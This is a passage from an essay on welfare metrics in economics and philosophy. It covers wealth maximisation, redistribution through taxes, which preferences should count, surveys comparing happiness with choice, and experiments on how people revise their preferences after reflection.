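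Neither Harsanyi's rule nor Rawls's is to maximize wealth. Suppose everyone in one society earns £40,000, while in a second society half the people earn £10,000 and half earn £80,000. The second has the higher average income, at £45,000. But someone whose welfare is the logarithm of income would choose the first, because an even chance of £10,000 or £80,000 is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed income of about £28,000. Only someone indifferent to risk would always choose the higher average. Manski doubts that all rational people would agree on either Harsanyi's rule or Rawls's, and his doubt applies equally to Posner's rule of maximizing wealth.

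### Is wealth worth having for its own sake?

Posner defined a society's wealth as the money value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay for things they lack or accept for things they own. Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, asked why more wealth would make a society better. In his example, Derek has a book he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensation and gives it to Amartya, wealth rises by a dollar.

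Dworkin then adds that Derek is poor and sick, loves the book, and would sell it only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer still raises wealth, but it is hard to say how it improves the society. Anyone who thinks it is an improvement, but not a large enough one to justify the theft, has to explain what the improvement is.

The example is effective against the claim that wealth is valuable in itself, but much less effective against the claim that rules which raise wealth also tend to improve people's lives over time. Posner later relied more on a practical defence of this kind. That defence depends on evidence about who gains and loses over the years, so it depends on Hicks's claim and the conditions under which that claim holds.

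### Leaving distribution to taxes

Kaplow and Shavell accept that distribution matters but think legal rules are the wrong tool for it. In 1994 they compared redistribution through the courts with redistribution through income tax. Suppose courts charge rich people more than the harm they cause. A driver who earns £200,000 pays an extra £2,000 a year, which goes to poorer people, and spends another £500 on excessive precautions. The more she earns, the more the rule costs her, so it discourages earning just as a tax does.

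A government could instead charge every driver for the actual harm and collect £2,250 from this driver in income tax. She would save £250, and the poorer people would receive £250 more. She would have at least as much reason to earn, because the tax would take a slightly smaller share of her income than the rule did. Everyone would gain because nobody would waste money on excessive precautions.

The argument also answers the objection that, because taxation is costly, it is better to redistribute by choosing projects that favour the poor. Benefits that shrink as people earn more discourage earning, as taxes do. So if only 60p of each pound taken from a rich person reaches a poor one, choosing such projects instead would still incur much of the loss.

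This works only if the government actually changes the tax. If it adopts the efficient rule and leaves taxes alone, the driver keeps the whole £2,500 and poorer people lose £2,000. The rule still passes the compensation test, but poorer people have no more reason to endorse it than Carol has to endorse a repainting without compensation.

Income tax also compensates people according to their income rather than their losses. Suppose the town had ten residents on Carol's income, and only Carol used the early bus. If the council taxed away Amira and Ben's entire £3,500 gain and shared it equally among the ten, Carol would receive £350 for a loss of £2,000. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is therefore stronger for redistribution between income groups than for compensating people harmed by a particular project.

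In later work, Kaplow and Shavell attacked every principle that gives weight to something other than people's welfare. Suppose a council believes that those who cause congestion ought to pay for it, whatever the effect on anyone's welfare. Plan A follows this principle and plan B doesn't, but each resident is as well off under A as under B. The council therefore ranks A above B. If B also gave every resident a small enough sum of money, the council would still prefer A, although every resident would be better off under B. Kaplow and Shavell showed that any principle of this kind can favor a plan that is worse for everyone, provided that the ranking changes smoothly and there is some good that everyone wants more of.

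A council can avoid the result by using its principle only to break ties, because it then switches to B as soon as the residents gain anything. It would also avoid the result if its principle were an absolute rule that could never apply to two plans with the same welfare, though such a rule is hard to think of.

Whether the result implies that people would approve depends on what "better off" means. If the residents care about who pays for congestion, and their welfare includes everything they care about, they prefer the improved B, all things considered. If welfare means only self-interest, they could be better off under B and still choose A on reflection. Everyone may therefore endorse a principle that makes everyone worse off in this narrower sense.

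The theorem is also a problem for anyone who wants to maximise national income. Suppose everybody works longer and earns £100 more, which exactly makes up for the lost free time. If each person then loses £1, national income is still £99 per person higher than at the start, but everyone is worse off. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports metrics built from people's welfare, and supports using wealth as a metric only where wealth and welfare move together.

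### Which wants should count

Each version of the argument relies on people's wants, so its conclusion depends on which wants the metric includes. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson says to include as many as possible, and he lists those of racists, slave owners, animals, robots, the dead, and future people who may never exist. He expects the deals to give racists little if other people object to racism strongly enough, because those people's wants count too.

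How well counting other people's offence at discrimination protects anyone depends on how many people are offended and how much they would pay. Suppose the members of a swimming club would together pay £5,000 to keep out a family from a minority group, and the family could pay £1,000 to get in. Admission is efficient only if other people's offence at the exclusion is worth more than £4,000. It might be worth ten times that in a tolerant and prosperous town, but in a hostile town the neighbours might side with the club, and the same rule would exclude the family by a wider margin.

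Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, so he would leave out the club's wish. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards a sadist does not require helping him hurt someone. Excluding such preferences protects the family in a hostile town, but somebody has to decide which preferences are antisocial. A wish to keep a street quiet might be innocent, or it might be directed at the people who would move in.

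The economist Daniel Acland would count only preferences over matters in which individuals should be sovereign. Amira's preference for a shorter drive would count because her own time is plausibly hers to value. Her views about whom the club admits might not, even if they were generous, because a community may want to settle that question by debate or law. A cost-benefit analysis would then cover fewer preferences, and the people using it would have to decide which ones count before adding them up.

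Manski argues for counting more of people's preferences than economists usually do. People may care how benefits are spread across the population, whether an action is right whatever its results, and how a government combines their preferences. Economists usually assume that people care only about what happens to themselves. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's reason for this convention, which is that a person's share of resources should not depend on how much goodwill or malice others feel towards her.

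Including such concerns can reverse a decision. If Amira would pay £1,600 to keep the bus lane for Carol's sake, the value of the repainting to her falls from £3,000 to £1,400, and the town's total falls from £1,500 to minus £100. The new total better reflects what Amira would say about the arrangement as a whole. But Carol keeps the bus lane only because a rich neighbour happens to care about her. Ben could offer less even if he cared as much, and a poor resident whom nobody much liked would get no protection.

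A council that asks people which method they prefer still needs a method for settling their disagreements. If Amira wants it to add up willingness to pay and Carol wants it to count votes, the first method would favour Amira's choice and the second might favour Carol's.

Reflective endorsement is a reason to prefer Manski's broader list to the usual narrow one, because people who think carefully about a policy do consider fairness and procedure. But reflection doesn't guarantee that people will give up hateful wants. Some would disappear with better information, such as a fear based on a false rumour about the family, but others might survive however much people learned. Excluding those from a metric would protect people better, but the metric would then track what its users endorse on reflection less closely.

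### Growth within limits set by rights

Weighing one person's gain against another's loss is hard, and the economist Tyler Cowen tries to avoid many of these disputes by looking at large differences in wealth. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, he thinks that life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. He concludes that a society should choose whatever leads to much greater wealth, which means pursuing the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain.

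The case depends on compound growth. If the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been about that of Mexico. After 55.5 years, an extra two percentage points of growth a year would make a country's income three times what it would otherwise have been. Cowen also thinks the well-being of future people should not count for less merely because it is distant, so he gives these later gains great weight.

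Cowen's idea of growth is broader than growth in gross domestic product. In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, he calls the quantity to maximise Wealth Plus, which also includes leisure, work done at home and the natural environment. He holds that absolute human rights limit what a government may do to raise it. For instance, it may not enslave a minority to speed up growth, however large the eventual gains.

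These additions remove some of the worst results of maximising wealth, but they bring back questions that Cowen hoped to avoid. Someone has to decide how much an hour of leisure or a clean river adds to Wealth Plus. Cowen also mentions rights without setting out their scope, and his outline is open to Manski's complaint that philosophers who put rights first rarely explain what to do when two rights conflict.

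Joshua Kim, a sociologist who replied to Cowen, accepted the arithmetic of growth but asked what people should give up for it. He would trade some growth for better-funded community colleges and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Even if growth were below 2% a year, he expected average American income to rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050. He wondered why people who are poor now should wait so that our grandchildren, who will be much richer anyway, can be richer still. Cowen's view that future well-being counts fully does not settle this question, because an extra dollar may still do more good for a poor person today than for a rich one later.

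Cowen's comparison of Denmark with its own past is persuasive about very large differences in wealth, but it is little help with a project like the bus lane. Repainting the lane is worth £1,500 a year, and nothing suggests that it would make the town's economy grow faster. Cowen also acknowledges that economists know more about which policies damage growth than about which greatly increase it, so he puts most weight on good institutions. Those may well leave Carol's grandchildren better off, but Carol would have to endorse the rule for their sake rather than her own.

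## Surveys: what people say they want compared with what happiness scores record

The arguments for efficiency rely on guesses about what people would accept. Surveys can replace some of these guesses, and are especially useful for testing measures such as average life satisfaction. A researcher can ask the same person which of two options would make her happier and which she would choose. If people always chose whatever they expected to make them happiest, a government that raised happiness would be giving them what they wanted, except where they mispredicted what would make them happy.

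### Choosing the less happy option

For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 adults interviewed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a choice between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that left time for only six hours of sleep. For each scenario, most respondents were asked which option they thought would make them happier (or, in some versions, more satisfied with life) and which they would choose.

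The two answers matched 83% of the time, but agreement varied widely between scenarios. The table gives the students' answers to five of them, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Answers matched | Most common mismatch | Opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free apple or a free orange | 95% | 3% expected to be happier with the apple but chose the orange | 2% |
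| A family gathering or saving the $500 air fare | 83% | 12% expected to be happier at the gathering but saved the money | 5% |
| More sleep or more pay | 75% | 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the pay | 1% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% expected to be happier at the sociable college but chose the selective one | 3% |
| An interesting internship or a boring one that helps a career | 62% | 35% expected to be happier in the interesting one but chose the boring one | 3% |

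The researchers included the apple and orange as a check, because they could think of little besides enjoyment that would separate the two. They based the gathering, college and internship scenarios on decisions that students had listed as important in their own lives, and happiness was generally a poorer guide to choices of this kind.

These mismatches matter more for an aggregate metric than one would expect from the 83%, because they mostly go in one direction and do not cancel out. In the internship scenario, 62% of the students expected to be happier in the interesting post, but only 30% would have chosen it. A university that assigned internships by expected happiness would override the choices of 38% of these students, nearly all of whom wanted the boring post.

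Some of the gap comes from asking the same person both questions, since she may think she is supposed to give different answers. When the researchers put the two questions to separate groups, the average gap between the share who favoured an option for happiness and the share who chose it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Asking the same person both questions can also hide a difference, if she repeats her first answer to save effort. The researchers suspect that some people did this in the telephone sample, which covered only the two jobs and in which 92% of answers matched.

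Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare each pair of options on eleven other aspects of life. Among students who expected the same happiness from an option, those who thought it would give them a greater sense of purpose were more likely to choose it. Control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also made a difference. But expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, explaining 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios. The other eleven aspects explained 21% on their own, and all twelve together explained 41%. For the internships, adding the other aspects to expected happiness raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

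A mismatch may be evidence against the happiness score or against the choice. Some psychologists regard such choices as mistakes that people make by giving too much weight to things that are easy to count, such as salary. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatches they had made were errors, though 23% thought they would regret them. Mismatches were equally common, at 22%, in versions of the survey that asked about happiness in life as a whole and in versions that asked about the few minutes after the choice, so the students were not simply giving up happiness now for more of it later.

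In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, more people favoured the money when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This affects the prices that economists derive from satisfaction scores. Suppose cleaner air raises average satisfaction by 0.1 points and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.05. An analyst would value the cleaner air at £2,000 a year. If money counts twice as much in people's choices as in their satisfaction scores, they would pay only £1,000 for the same air. An analyst who uses satisfaction scores and one who uses choices could therefore disagree about a clean-air policy even if both have measured correctly.

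The researchers also gave students two scenarios about social change. Average reported well-being in the United States has hardly risen in decades, and among women it has fallen since the 1970s. Some students said they would rather have been born in 1990 than in 1950 even though they thought they would have been happier with the earlier date, and fewer said the reverse. Similarly, some chose a world with women's expanded freedoms even though they expected to be less happy in it, and fewer chose a world without those freedoms despite expecting to be less happy there. These answers suggest that happiness scores can stay flat or fall even when society changes in ways people want, though the students all came from one university.

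### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone inside it might feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. If he was right, even a perfect measure of pleasant experience would rank some lives differently than the people choosing between them would.

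Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, but entering would mean abandoning their current life as well as reality. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) separated the two in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* by reversing the story. His students imagined learning that they were already in a machine by mistake and could either stay or return to reality. When their real life was in a high-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% did. When they would have woken up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the students split evenly.

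The prison version doesn't show much, since someone can value reality and still prefer to avoid prison. The Monaco version is more informative because leaving the machine would bring both reality and wealth, yet half the students preferred the life they knew. A preference for the status quo therefore probably explains part of the refusal in Nozick's original version too. That preference need not be irrational. A person who learns that a computer produced her family and friends may still not want to exchange them for strangers after twenty years together.

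Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the status quo from the question altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* When he gave people a version of Nozick's scenario, 84% refused the machine, but some of them gave reasons Nozick had meant to rule out, such as a fear that it would break down. Weijers then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Respondents divided almost evenly on whether the machine or reality would be better for the stranger from then on.

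The near-even split is weaker support for Nozick than the 84% was, but it doesn't show that reality is unimportant. The machine offered the more enjoyable life, so everyone who chose reality for the stranger gave up some of his enjoyment. Those who chose the machine may also have valued reality, but not enough to outweigh the extra enjoyment. The result is hard to reconcile with a metric that counts only pleasant experience, unless the roughly half of respondents who chose reality would change their minds on reflection.

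### Estimating how much each aspect of life counts

If people want purpose, freedom and healthy children as well as happiness, a government could measure all of these. Some statistical offices publish such measures side by side, but combining them into one index requires deciding how much weight each should get. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, proposed taking the weights from people's own choices instead of from experts. They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between imaginary options that differed in a few of these aspects.

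Their method relies on marginal utility, which here means how much one more point on an aspect adds to a person's welfare. For small changes,

change in welfare ≈ M₁ × change in aspect 1 + M₂ × change in aspect 2 + …

where M₁ is the marginal utility of the first aspect, and so on. Choices can't reveal the size of M₁ or M₂ alone, but they can reveal the ratio between them.

Suppose Carol rates her family's happiness and her own calm from 0 to 100. With everything else unchanged, she would rather have 2 more points of family happiness than 5 more points of calm, so a point of family happiness is worth more than 2.5 points of calm to her. But she would choose 8 more points of calm over the 2 points of family happiness, so a point of family happiness is worth less than 4 points of calm. More choices would narrow the range, perhaps to about 3.

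An index for Carol would then multiply changes in her family's happiness by 3 and add changes in her calm. If a new shift pattern made her 5 points calmer and her family 2 points less happy, the index would fall by 1, since 5 − (3 × 2) = −1. An official who added the two ratings without weighting them would see the total rise by 3 and recommend a change that Carol would turn down.

People do not answer this consistently, so researchers estimate the ratio from how often they choose each option. In the version that the same group used later, the probability that Carol chooses family happiness is

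Φ[(ln(M₁/M₂) + ln(points of family happiness/points of calm)) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how erratic her answers are. If the ratio is 3 and σ is 0.5, she would choose 2 points of family happiness over 5 points of calm 64% of the time, and 4 points over 5 points 96% of the time. The researchers work backwards from thousands of such choices to the ratios that best explain them.

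In the 2012 results, happiness and life satisfaction were among the aspects with the largest weights. But several aspects that governments measure less often had weights at least as large, including a family's well-being, financial and physical security, freedom of choice, and a sense that one's life has meaning. In scenarios where respondents voted between policies affecting everyone in the country, they also gave high weights to political rights, other people's morality, and compassion towards the poor.

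The two kinds of question therefore yield different weights, and a government would have to choose between them. The policy votes come closer to showing what arrangements people would endorse. But an index built from them can count some people more than once. If Amira's index includes how Carol is doing, and the town adds Amira's index to Carol's, Carol's gains count twice. Benjamin and colleagues did not try to settle how to add up people's indices, so they answered only part of Hicks's question about weights.

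### What people would improve first

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on a larger scale. Respondents rated aspects of their lives over the past year, then chose between small changes to those ratings, such as 4 more points for one aspect or 5 more for another. The paper's May 2025 summary lists 3,358 respondents, but only 896 of them had completed the questions on all 126 aspects in the main analysis. The latest summary gives the sample as 896 people, who made over half a million choices.

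Family, money and health ranked highest. For parents, a one-point improvement in their children's health was worth about 67 times as much as the same improvement in an average aspect. Most of the other highly ranked aspects were worth 5 to 20 times the average. In an earlier ranking by Benjamin and colleagues, a partner's health came second and the health of parents and siblings came third. Satisfaction with life was worth only about twice the average, and status symbols and many public goods ranked near the bottom.

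The weights of 2 for satisfaction and 67 for children's health show that satisfaction is not all respondents want, but they do not show that a government relying on average satisfaction would rank policies badly. The survey told respondents to hold all other aspects of their lives constant, so a parent who chose an extra point of satisfaction was choosing to feel better about a life in which nothing else had improved, including her children's health. In practice, a policy that made her children healthier would probably also make her more satisfied. Whether satisfaction scores would rank such policies well depends on how much her score rises when her children get better, which these choices do not measure.

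The low ranking of public goods also depends on the instructions. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues' *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (2026) shows that the follow-up surveys asked respondents to consider only themselves and their loved ones. The surveys told them to imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, perhaps one with more trustworthy courts, while everyone else's life stayed the same on both. This is a sensible way to measure what better courts are worth to one household, but it excludes most of the reasons a citizen might want them. An index built from these weights therefore could not match what citizens would endorse for their country.

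Respondents might also have exaggerated how much they cared about their children to avoid looking selfish. The researchers asked which aspects someone might be embarrassed to want openly, and found that these tended to get lower weights. The link explained only 15% of the variation in weights, and correcting for it left the ranking much the same. Children's health stayed far ahead of earning more than the neighbours, though by a smaller margin. Measuring changes in standard deviations instead of points also produced almost the same order.

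The sample is a more serious limitation. The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They were more likely than other Americans to have finished college and less likely to have a high income, and the final 896 were those willing to make about 640 choices each. Their ranking may not hold for the United States as a whole, and is even less likely to hold for other countries.

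Even within this sample, people differed a lot in the weights they gave to different aspects of life. The weights varied much more within groups of the same age, sex or income than between them, so a government could not account for the differences by using separate weights for the old and the young. Older respondents gave more weight to physical health, probably because they were less healthy. Age made little difference to the weight people gave to calm and time with loved ones.

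The researchers explain many of these differences by supply and demand. Carol may have little free time because she can't get more or because she doesn't want more. She would give her free time the same low rating in both cases, but in the first she would value another hour more highly, and only then would she gain much from a policy that gave her more. An average rating can't distinguish the two cases, but combining ratings with choices helps to do so. This combination doesn't help with people who have adapted to their circumstances, since someone who has stopped hoping for free evenings may answer like someone who never wanted them.

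### What people have in mind when they rate their lives

Another weakness of average satisfaction scores is that people may interpret the same question differently. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" A respondent could think about this month or her whole career, and about herself or her family. According to *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), the standard questions came from marriage researchers, psychologists, gerontologists and others between the 1920s and the 1970s. None of them was trying to measure what economists mean by welfare.

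For *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues ran two American surveys, of about 3,000 and 1,500 people. Respondents answered a question about their well-being and then reported how much weight they had given in their answer to various parts of life, periods of time and groups of people.

When people answered the usual questions about happiness or life satisfaction, they thought, on average, mostly about the present, somewhat about the past and less about the future. They gave themselves the most weight, their immediate family the next most, and everyone else little or none. So the scores don't fit either of the two simplest interpretations, that they measure how a person feels at the moment or that they measure how good her life is as a whole.

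The distinction can change a policy's apparent effect. Suppose two bus drivers would each rate the present at 5 and the future at 8. One thinks only about the present and reports 5, while the other gives both periods equal weight and reports 6.5. The bus company then cancels their training and pays them a bonus, which raises the present to 6 and lowers the future to 6. Both drivers now report 6. The average has risen from 5.75 to 6, although both drivers are worse off if the two periods matter equally.

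The error is harder to correct because some groups focused on the present more than others. In the first survey, these were women and unemployed people, and in the second, they were young people and those on low incomes. Because the groups differed between surveys, it is hard to know what correction to apply. If poorer people do tend to answer about the present, a policy that helps them now but harms them later will look better than it should.

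The same ambiguity affects monetary estimates. Economists estimate the cost of unemployment by comparing how much unemployment lowers reported well-being with how much extra income raises it. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the resulting figure is a one-off cost if the scores measure welfare at the moment, but an annual cost, under some simplifying assumptions, if they measure lifetime welfare. The second interpretation makes the total many times larger, and economists have used the same scores under both interpretations.

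People also differ in how happy they want to be. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports a cross-cultural survey in which 97% of people preferred being happy to being unhappy, and more than 70% wanted to be happier than they were. But the ideal level varied between cultures and tended to be highest in societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). A country with a lower average happiness score may therefore be closer to what its people want than one with a higher score.

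Better questions would solve part of the problem. When Benjamin and colleagues replaced "personal" with "family" in a question about well-being, respondents gave their families much more weight. A question about happiness yesterday came close to measuring only the present, and different groups interpreted it more similarly. A statistical office could therefore decide what it wants to measure and word its questions to match, though the results would no longer be comparable with decades of older answers. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes work with government agencies in New Zealand and Israel to test alternatives.

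### How much thought goes into an answer

All these studies treat what people say they would choose as evidence of what they want. Benjamin and colleagues call the assumption that such statements are unbiased "surely wrong", because respondents may, for example, favour whatever sounds more respectable. They still prefer this assumption to relying on experts' opinions. They think a hypothetical choice may even be better evidence of welfare than a real one, because a calm respondent may set aside temptation or prejudice. That would bring answers closer to what respondents would endorse on reflection, but the surveys do not test whether respondents set these influences aside.

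The conditions were not ideal for careful thought. The first of the 2025 study's surveys contained 36 ratings and 72 choices, along with other questions, and the typical respondent finished in 36 minutes, an average of at most 20 seconds per rating or choice. Nobody gave respondents new information or arguments, or asked them to defend an answer. Someone who chose 2 points of family happiness over 5 points of calm in 20 seconds might reverse her answer after talking with her family.

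The options were also imaginary, so a careless answer had no consequences for respondents. Earlier field experiments suggest that when no money changes hands, people overstate the total they would pay for something but value small improvements about the same as when they really pay. This is somewhat reassuring about the weights, which concern small improvements. It is less clear that the result extends from goods in a shop to things nobody can buy, such as a sense of purpose.

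The 2012 study of choice and happiness came closest to asking about endorsement. After some respondents had said which option they would choose, the researchers asked which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of cases, more often than choices differed from expected happiness. A student might expect to stay up late with friends but wish she would go to bed. The question is close to asking about what Frankfurt called second-order desires, and the answers suggest that even what people say they would choose is an unreliable guide to what they approve of.

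The mismatches between happiness and choice persisted when Benjamin and colleagues repeated their analysis using what people wanted themselves to choose, which suggests that they were not only failures of self-control. Purpose, family and the other aspects still helped to explain people's answers after the analysis accounted for expected happiness. People who wanted themselves to take the option they expected to make them less happy had considered the choice twice, although only for a few seconds and without learning anything new. Experiments that give people reasons to reconsider can test whether such preferences last.

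## Experiments: what people choose after thinking again

A researcher can test a preference by giving someone a reason to reconsider it and letting her choose again. If she changes her mind, she may have reflected, or she may have guessed which answer the researcher wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Most of these experiments include some check for demand effects, but some checks can rule out much more than others.

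### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between imaginary gambles. A common version of the problem uses a lottery with 100 tickets. A person first chooses between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
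| Option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them certain to be rich, and D, because they will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the bigger prize. Savage made the same choices, although they violate a principle of his own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they are no reason to prefer either option in a pair. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Anyone who chooses A should therefore choose C. When Savage worked this out, he reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

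The problem matters for welfare metrics because Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare assumes that people rank gambles by expected utility, which requires Savage's principle. If people would rather give up the principle than change their choices, his argument relies on preferences they would not endorse.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put hypothetical choices of this kind to 29 people. Those who broke the principle then read Savage's argument for keeping to it, and those who kept to it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

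Economists in Germany later repeated the experiment with 147 participants who could win real money. At first, 87 of them kept to the principle and 60 broke it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 switched to keeping it. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, nearly all in the way Allais had defended. Although 65 people changed sides, the number who kept to the principle fell only from 87 to 86.

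If the economists had presented only one argument, reflection would have seemed to support the principle if the argument was Savage's and to undermine it if it was Allais's. Politeness to the experimenters may explain some of the switching, but it would probably have made the two arguments about equally successful, and Savage's persuaded 53% of its readers while Allais's persuaded 36%. This difference is only weak evidence that something besides politeness was involved, because the arguments went to different people. A person seeking a wide reflective equilibrium would read both arguments before choosing again, but nobody in the experiment did.

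### Accepting a principle and then breaking it

An experimenter can avoid arguing for a principle by showing people one they have already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The participants first looked at six principles of rational choice, drawn as diagrams with coloured circles. For each one, they decided whether to let the principle choose a lottery for them or to choose for themselves. Their payment could depend on this decision, so they had a reason to accept only principles they wanted to follow.

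One of the principles is that taking away an option a person did not choose should not change her choice. Suppose she can have a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7. She takes the chance of $10, which is plainly better than the chance of $7. But when only the first two options are available, she takes the chance of $6. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lotteries likely to produce such conflicts. They then showed each participant the principle she had accepted beside the choices that broke it, and explained the conflict. She could change her choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was.

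Participants accepted the principles about 85% of the time, but accepting one did not make them more likely to follow it. They broke principles they had accepted in 30% of the relevant choices and principles they had not accepted in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what they did about the 468 conflicts, with five of the six principles listed separately. It omits the few cases in which people changed both the principle and their choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

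| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
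| Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the six principles | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When participants changed something, they usually changed the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The conflicts that participants left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants may have wanted to keep both the principle and an exception to it, but others were probably tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they faced one for a given principle and 40% the last time. That difference could be due to chance, but in a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

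The last row of the table is a check for demand effects. The researchers mixed in absurd rules, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants accepted these only about 10% of the time. When people resolved a conflict by changing either the rule or their choices, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time for sensible rules and 36% of the time for absurd ones. The gap suggests that participants were responding to what the rules meant. But 36% is high for rules that hardly anyone could want, so some people apparently adjust their choices to fit whatever rule they are shown.

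Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one principle at a time, accounting for the dependence between each person's answers. People corrected their choices clearly more often for a sensible principle than for its opposite in only two cases, the principle about removing an option and the one about preferring A to C. For some of the others there is too little data to tell. For example, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of giving the same answer to the same question, so there is almost nothing to compare with the 79% for that principle.

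There is more evidence on the principle about mixing in a third lottery, which is closely related to Savage's. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in the same percentage. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the principle (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If reflection favoured the principle, we would expect more reflective people to side with it at least as readily as the others, but a correlation in one online sample is weak evidence.

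Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 Americans, using only the principle about removing an option. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the principle and 7% of their violations of its opposite. This confirms the original finding for that principle, with a smaller effect. However, 51% of participants accepted the opposite principle, compared with 12% in the original laboratory experiment. Many of them probably did not understand what they were accepting, so the 78% acceptance rate for the principle itself is also less impressive.

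Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple principles but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. If so, a person could leave a choice alone because she stands by it or because she can't see what is wrong with it, and the record of her choices wouldn't show which. More explanation might separate the two, but it would also bring back the experimenter's influence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that arguing with people and reminding them of what they accepted both involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

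These experiments give more support to a metric that needs only consistent rankings than to one that needs expected utility. Most people who notice that their preferences are circular want to fix them, but it is much less clear that they want to follow Savage's axioms for expected utility.

### Second thoughts about retirement

Small lotteries are very different from the choices that shape people's lives. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. The students saw the same decision in several forms. One form showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed the combined 25% chance. In one pair of plans, 25% of students chose the first plan when they saw the chances in stages, and 43% chose it when they saw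 them combined.

The researchers then showed each student pairs of her own answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could keep both, change one or reverse both. About half of the pairs already agreed and served as placebos. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, revisions made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. By the end of the second session, conflicts had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%.

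The placebos show that students did not change an answer merely because someone asked about it. They don't rule out that students changed answers out of embarrassment, since only the conflicting pairs came with a statement that the student had chosen different plans in the two questions.

Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. A student who only wanted to look consistent could have settled each conflict either way, and would have had no reason to settle it the same way weeks later. The share of choices that matched between sessions rose from 68.1% before reconsideration to 72.2% afterward, and from 72.5% to 77.7% for students who saw the same sums of money both times. These increases are small, but they suggest that the students were moving towards views they would keep. More than a fifth of the final choices still differed between sessions, even with identical sums.

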